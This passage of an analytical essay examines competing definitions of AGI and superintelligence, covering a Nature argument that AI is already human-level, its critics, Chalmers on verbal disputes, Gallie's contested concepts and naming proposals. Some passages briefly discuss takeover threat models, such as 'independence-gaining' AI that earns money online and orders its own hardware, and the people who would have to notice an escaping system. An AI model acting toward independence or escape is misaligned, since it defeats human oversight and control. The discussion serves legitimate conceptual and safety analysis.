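**The best human and the expert group.** A system that does not outperform the best human on each task does not outperform groups of experts either. Astra may have outperformed both on prime gaps, but both definitions require success at nearly everything.

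Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a court that took "human" to mean the median adult might find that Astra exceeds human performance in most domains, but Astra would not meet that test if "human" meant the best human. Nobody can run the bill's other test, which is about disempowering humanity.

**The White House order.** Astra qualifies as Super Intelligence whatever its scores, and so does the weakest model in OpenAI's comparison.

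### The argument that human-level AI has already arrived

Seven months before Astra's release, four professors at the University of California, San Diego argued in the journal Nature that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on a philosophy news site with replies from readers, quotes much of the argument. Its main steps are:

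1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. No individual human can do every cognitive task that people can do, and nobody is free of errors.
3. So general intelligence cannot require doing every task, or doing any task perfectly.
4. People infer general intelligence in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
5. Current language models supply at least as much evidence of this kind as most people do.
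6. So by the standard that people apply to one another, these models have general intelligence.

The first three steps are convincing, since few people reach even the median on every task. But they show only that a standard is too high, not that a model meets the right one, so the conclusion depends on the fifth step.

People can often learn skills they lack. A lawyer who cannot read X-rays, for example, could have trained as a radiologist. If general intelligence is the ability to learn almost anything, as ARC Prize believes, the lawyer has it despite the gap. But a list of what a model can do today isn't enough to show that the model has it too.

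Chen and colleagues answer several objections in advance. One is that models do nothing until someone asks, and they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when questioned. Another is that models have no bodies, and they reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Models also need far more examples than children do, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year.

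The philosopher Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues change their definition partway through. They begin with the tasks that humans can do, some of which require movement, and then dismiss such tasks as "an anthropocentric bias". The radio alien may well be intelligent, but it cannot do those tasks. Chen and colleagues could exclude physical tasks from the start, as most definitions in this field do, but they would then be defending a narrower claim.

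The longest reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant reliable, flexible ability in unfamiliar situations, and that people now announce its arrival only because they have replaced this idea with test scores. A model trained for a test may fail when conditions change slightly. They also point out that different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but stayed confident where the evidence was thin, while people became cautious or declined to judge.

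Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who replied on Daily Nous, argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A table that listed a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test, and no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks it proves that what an observer should conclude from behaviour depends on what produced it. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, unless they know that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

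In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers can already explain the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence, because they know that the models predict the next piece of text by statistical methods. Vannacci argues that no such alternative explanation is available for human behaviour. But neuroscience may one day explain human behaviour in terms of cells and signals, and people would still be intelligent. A complete explanation of how a system works therefore cannot by itself show that the system lacks intelligence.

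### Disputed facts and different comparison groups

This dispute is partly about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems do not generalise reliably to new situations and struggle with long tasks, while Chen and colleagues think the evidence of general ability is already sufficient. Experiments can help settle this, and one result has changed since they wrote. In spring 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which supported the critics. By September Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, which supports Chen and colleagues, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. The critics still have the better evidence on long, open-ended work, though it concerns Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Astra. Repeating the research experiment with Astra would be informative.

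Elsewhere the two sides compare AI with different people. Chen and colleagues compare it with one ordinary person, who has gaps and makes mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies, the earliest from 2023, in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. Those studies compare a model with workers in their own jobs. An ordinary adult would also fail most of the tasks in an occupation chosen at random, so a model could have the breadth of one person and still fall short of the workforce. According to Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the University of California, Chen thinks the debate confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. This is a fair reply to the evidence about occupations but a weaker one to the evidence about unreliability, because an ordinary person also notices when a claim has little support.

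Maudlin and Vannacci, unlike Chen and colleagues, deny that performance is enough for intelligence, whichever humans set the standard. Even a model that beat every expert group at every task would not change their minds about its intelligence. It would still be superintelligent by every definition in the table of verdicts, because those definitions are all based on what a system can do.

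## Why the definitions have not converged

Better tests could settle some of the dispute about Astra, but they would not produce an agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Supporters and critics largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

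Aguilera Briones also took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the definition measures | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | No |
| A profile of mental abilities, as in psychological testing | No |
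| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Ability to replace paid workers | Undecided without evidence from workplaces |

One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another assessor might fill in the table differently. But the same evidence can lead to different answers under different definitions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so.

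### Different purposes

The definitions may not have converged because people want them for different purposes. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". Among the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), one from 1997 requires a system to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Another concerns the tasks people do for pay. An army would care more about the first definition, and a labour economist about the second.

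People who discuss superintelligence usually want to know one of three things, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Question | People who matter | Tasks that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Will it replace workers? | Those who now do the job | The tasks in that job, at a competitive price |
| Will it start a cycle of self-improvement? | The best teams of AI researchers | AI research |
| Could people lose control of it? | Everyone who would try to stop it | Planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design |

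No single threshold would suit both an economist studying job losses and an AI safety researcher studying intelligence explosions. A machine that did clerical work as well as the median clerk for $2 an hour could replace millions of clerks, even if it were useless at designing AI. An intelligence explosion could start with a machine that outperformed the best AI researchers but, at $100,000 an hour, was too expensive to replace any clerks.

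Several of the differences between definitions come from their different purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute limits the cost of running an AGI because it is interested in work, while Good, who was interested in AI self-improvement, set no cost limit. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Military ability matters to an argument about losing control of AI, but it would be an odd requirement in a forecast about office jobs.

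Differences in purpose are a weaker explanation when people want the same thing. The 2025 petition and the Sanders–Casar bill are both meant to stop machines that could escape control, but the petition's threshold is far higher. Google DeepMind's 2023 and 2026 definitions also share a purpose but use different comparison groups. People who share a purpose can still disagree about how large a safety margin to leave, or whether to treat a thousand copies of a model as one machine.

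### No authority over the word

No organisation has the standing to settle the definition of superintelligence. Astronomers once had a similar problem with "planet", but in 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded Pluto, and most textbooks followed it.

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition in practice gains power, because a claim that AGI has arrived can change company valuations, trigger regulation and redirect public research. Governments that adopt someone else's definition should therefore ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check the result and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones calls a government's ability to do this "definitional sovereignty".

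These questions matter most when a definition has legal force, as it would under the Sanders–Casar bill, because someone must then determine whether a particular system meets it, which a philosophical essay does not require.

However, an official definition applies only within the issuing authority's jurisdiction. The White House could rename AI throughout the executive branch, but its order did not change how Google DeepMind or the Chinese government uses the word. The lack of an authority also cannot explain why people change definitions in texts they control. Bostrom gives two definitions in one book, and Sanders and Casar altered their bill's performance test within three weeks.

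### Who gains from which definition

Companies may prefer a low threshold because a claim to have built superintelligence would attract customers and investors. Critics who have long doubted the technology look better if no system has met the threshold. Campaigners get more attention with a word that sounds alarming.

These motives are more often asserted than documented. Aguilera Briones writes that the leading AI companies' definitions fit their own plans and accounts of risk, and that "AGI" spread as a marketing and fundraising term before it had testable content. An opinion article by ITWeb, a South African technology news site, argues that companies which promise extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. Neither cites a document showing that a company chose a definition for commercial reasons. Internal company documents would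 help. The ITWeb article mentions that the tobacco industry's own documents exposed its efforts to weaken public health measures.

Trump gave the clearest statement of a motive, saying publicly that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His statement is good evidence that this was one of his reasons, though he may have had others.

People's motives for proposing a definition are hard to infer from who benefits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to replace AGI with a goal that it says favours world models, which are programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has spent years on such models. The new goal would raise the standing of his research, but he presumably chose that research because he already thought it was the right approach.

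Companies don't all have the same interests either. Aguilera Briones mentions contracts whose terms depend on whether AGI exists. If a contract lets a partner sell a developer's models until AGI arrives, the developer gains from an early arrival and the partner from a late one.

The public statements of company leaders only partly fit the theory. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, announced that AGI had arrived. But the definitions of superintelligence that Zuckerberg and Altman gave in 2025 set very high standards, which delay when their companies can claim success. A distant goal might help a company keep raising money, but if commercial interest can explain a low threshold and a high one equally well, it doesn't explain why a company chose either.

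### Standards that move when machines succeed

People sometimes stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. If critics always did this, no machine could satisfy them.

But there can be a good reason to lower one's opinion of a test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a program has general intelligence. They expect a general program to pass a certain test 90 percent of the time and a narrow one to pass it 1 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

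odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if narrow)

so a pass multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the chance from 10 percent to 91 percent. Now suppose that engineers discover how to build narrow programs that pass half the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the chance rises to just 17 percent. The test measured less than people had thought, which is roughly what happened with chess. Programs became far better than any human player and still could do nothing else.

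A critic who reasons this way still has to combine the evidence. If a program passes ten independent tests and each pass multiplies the odds by 1.8, the odds rise by a factor of about 357, and the chance goes from 10 percent to about 98 percent. A critic who dismisses each test separately and stays at 10 percent really is moving the goalposts. The critic's best reply is that the tests are not independent, for example because developers trained the program for all of them in the same way.

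Checking what people said before the result also helps show whether they shifted their standard afterward. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. ARC Prize applied a similar standard when it declined to call Astra an AGI in 2026, and that standard covers much more than small games with fixed rules. A critic who had asked only for "human-level" AI would be harder to check. Majumdar blames the lack of a shared definition for encouraging such shifts.

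The AI effect explains little about why definitions of superintelligence differ. It would raise the threshold after machines met it, but some recent uses of the term, including the White House's, have lowered the threshold. Genewein and colleagues did set a higher threshold than the 2023 DeepMind paper, but no general system had yet met the lower one, so the AI effect doesn't explain that change either.

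### Barring the word

Some disputes about superintelligence are only about what the word means. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about the meaning of a term. His opening example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they separate two meanings of "go round". He does go round the squirrel if the phrase means to pass north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means to pass its front, side and back.

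Chalmers offers a method for finding out whether a dispute is of this kind:

1. Bar both sides from using the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about facts or values. If there is none, it is verbal.

He allows an exception for terms so basic that the language has no other words for the same subject, which may be true of "good." "Superintelligent" does not qualify, because people can describe what a machine does without using the word.

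Suppose Priya says that an AI system called Astra is superintelligent, and Tom denies it. Both have read the same test results. When they explain their views without using the word, Priya says that Astra outscores typical adults on the tests given to both, and Tom says that a well-organised group of experts would still beat Astra at many tasks. Each accepts the other's claim. If they can find nothing else to disagree about, they disagreed only about what "superintelligent" means.

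Other versions of the conversation end differently:

| Priya means | Tom means | What they still disagree about | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the median adult | Better than large groups of experts | Nothing | Verbal |
| Better than the best AI researchers at AI research | The same | Whether Astra can judge which research ideas deserve more work | Factual |
| Better than the median adult | Better than the best AI researchers at AI research | Whether Astra meets Tom's standard, as Priya believes | Partly verbal |

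An experiment could end the argument in the second version, but in the third it could only settle whether Astra meets Tom's standard. If Astra did badly, Priya would give up her claim about research but could keep calling Astra superintelligent, because it would still be better than the median adult.

Chalmers also suggests a shortcut, which is to give each side's meaning its own subscript, so Priya says Astra is superintelligent₁ and Tom says it isn't superintelligent₂. They can then ask which meaning matters for jobs or for safety, and may find a real disagreement there.

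Some arguments about words are still worth having under this method. Chalmers points out that the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" can have serious consequences in law, and that calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" changes people's attitude to it. "Superintelligence" works in both ways. The Sanders–Casar bill attaches a prison sentence to the word, and on America.gov it may affect how much people trust an answer. Barring the word from a debate about the bill would still help, because the debate would then be about which systems the government should ban. Lawmakers would have to write the answer into the bill.

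### An essentially contested concept?

Some philosophers think that certain words will always cause disputes, however carefully people use them. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives art, democracy and social justice as examples. He explains the idea with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and no judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and there is no rule for deciding between them.

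Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The first five define it, and the last two distinguish it from a confusion in which people use one word for several different things.

| Gallie's condition | Does superintelligence meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The term credits something with a valued achievement | Partly. Companies use it as praise, but campaigners use it as a warning |
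| 2. The achievement has many parts, though people value it as a whole | Yes. It covers many different abilities |
| 3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | Yes. No agreed weights exist for mathematics, persuasion or practical work |
| 4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | Mostly. Human abilities change with new tools, though a definition can fix a date |
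| 5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Among researchers, yes. Many other people don't notice the difference |
| 6. All sides trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| 7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the example achieved | Doubtful |

Condition 6 is the hardest to meet because no undisputed superintelligence has existed. For democracy, Gallie accepts a long and rather vague tradition of demands for equality, including the French Revolution, as its exemplar. Good's 1965 paper might play a similar role for superintelligence, but it describes a machine that nobody has built, and the White House order does not follow it. AGI has a better claim because most people accept humans as an example of general intelligence. But Aguilera Briones thinks AGI only partly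 fits Gallie's conditions and leaves open whether it meets this one.

Condition 7 fits a sport or an art better than a dangerous technology. Rival teams may bowl better because they compete for supporters. Rival definitions of superintelligence have made researchers more precise about comparison groups, which is useful but does not develop an achievement that all sides admire. Gallie accepts that such competition may do too much harm, for example if it creates savage political divisions.

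Superintelligence therefore meets most of the conditions that make a dispute likely, but probably not those that make it worth continuing. It looks more like several concepts that share a name, which people can separate by naming each one. Gallie thinks no evidence can finally defeat one side in a dispute about art or democracy, but evidence can show whether a machine beats the best chemists at chemistry.

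### "Overwhelming Superintelligence"

Contributors to LessWrong have debated how to name the separate concepts. One expected people to use "superintelligence" for systems that are somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, whatever anyone else preferred, because they would need a word for them. This contributor worried mainly about AI that far exceeds humanity as a whole, and proposed calling it "Overwhelming Superintelligence". The name is deliberately clumsy so that nobody will want to use it for something else.

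Several readers objected to giving up the plain word "superintelligence" so quickly. One quoted the definitions on Wikipedia and in Google's search summary, which both require a system to surpass the most gifted people or far surpass human intellect. This reader could not remember anyone, until very recently, using the word for a machine that beats most people at some specific tasks. Another argued that no existing AI was superintelligent in any of the senses under discussion, and that writers who wanted a stronger term could use "hyperintelligence". The second reader also thought researchers should choose words that help them think, and not abandon a word each time marketers misuse it.

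Another objection was that "overwhelming" combines an AI's intelligence with how well people have prepared for it, so the same system might be overwhelming one year and manageable the next. The proposer accepted this and saw it as an advantage, because people can avoid an overwhelming AI either by not building one or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

One commenter suggested "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly. Individual people have seized power over large parts of the world without being much more intelligent than those around them, so an AI might not need superintelligence to do the same. Another preferred "independence-gaining" AI for a system that could survive without human help, for instance by earning money online and ordering its own hardware. A third wanted to separate AI that people cannot control from AI that could build something people cannot control,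 because the two call for different precautions.

The proposal to give up the plain word looks more realistic since the White House order, which no group of researchers could have prevented. "Takeover-capable" seems the better name in a debate about control, because it describes what the system could do. It would be a poor replacement elsewhere, because people will also want a word for a machine that could cure diseases no human scientist can cure but could not take over anything.

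### Should people be the standard at all?

All these proposals still involve some comparison with people. Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are a bad standard for general intelligence because they are not general themselves. Evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. These tasks are easy for people and hard for computers, while chess has turned out to be much easier for computers. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player in history, but Goldfeder and colleagues say he is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

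Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to this argument in December 2025. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data.

For example, a row of 40 switches has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible settings, and a rule could assign "yes" or "no" to each. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise every answer. At one answer a second, this would take about 35,000 years. Hassabis could accept this calculation and reply that nobody needs to learn such a rule. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means, although Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that a brain could learn everything computable even with unlimited time.

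Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. But this definition still does not specify which humans the system must exceed. Measuring speed requires no comparison with people, but they set no minimum speed, and they leave it to others to decide which tasks are useful. They concede that human performance can be a helpful reference early in a system's development.

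Majumdar thinks that people differ too much to serve as a fixed standard. He adds that even an agreed sample of people would represent skill at only a narrow set of tasks. For example, people fail at large sums that any computer can do. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property.

He also shows how a verdict can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system must succeed at 95 percent of tasks and succeeds at 97 percent. If the examiners give 3 percent of the weight to a new task that it always fails, its success rate falls to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 percent, and it no longer passes. Majumdar describes the changes needed to overturn a verdict as arbitrarily small, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5 percent, and a system that passes comfortably would still pass after a smaller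 one. Astra's profile is uneven, though, so adding a few more tasks of the sort it fails could reverse a close result.

These are good reasons not to use "human level" as a scientific unit, but weaker reasons to stop comparing AI with people, because many practical questions are about particular people. A hospital considering a program to read X-rays needs to know whether the program does better than the hospital's own radiologists. Knowing that the program learned the skill in an hour would help little, since a program that took a week might make fewer mistakes.

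Overseeing an AI requires comparing it with whoever checks its work. Suppose an AI writes a program with 100 errors. A reviewer who understands the code might find 90 of them, and one who can barely follow it might find 20. The AI's work can become too hard for the second reviewer to check long before the AI outperforms the best programmer in the world. For oversight, a company's median reviewer and that reviewer's tools therefore matter more than the best human.

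For control, the relevant people are those who would have to notice a system escaping and shut it down. They might be a few engineers on a night shift or the security services of several countries. In each case, "human" refers to a group that someone could name and at least partly test. Majumdar's objection applies to definitions that don't specify the group.
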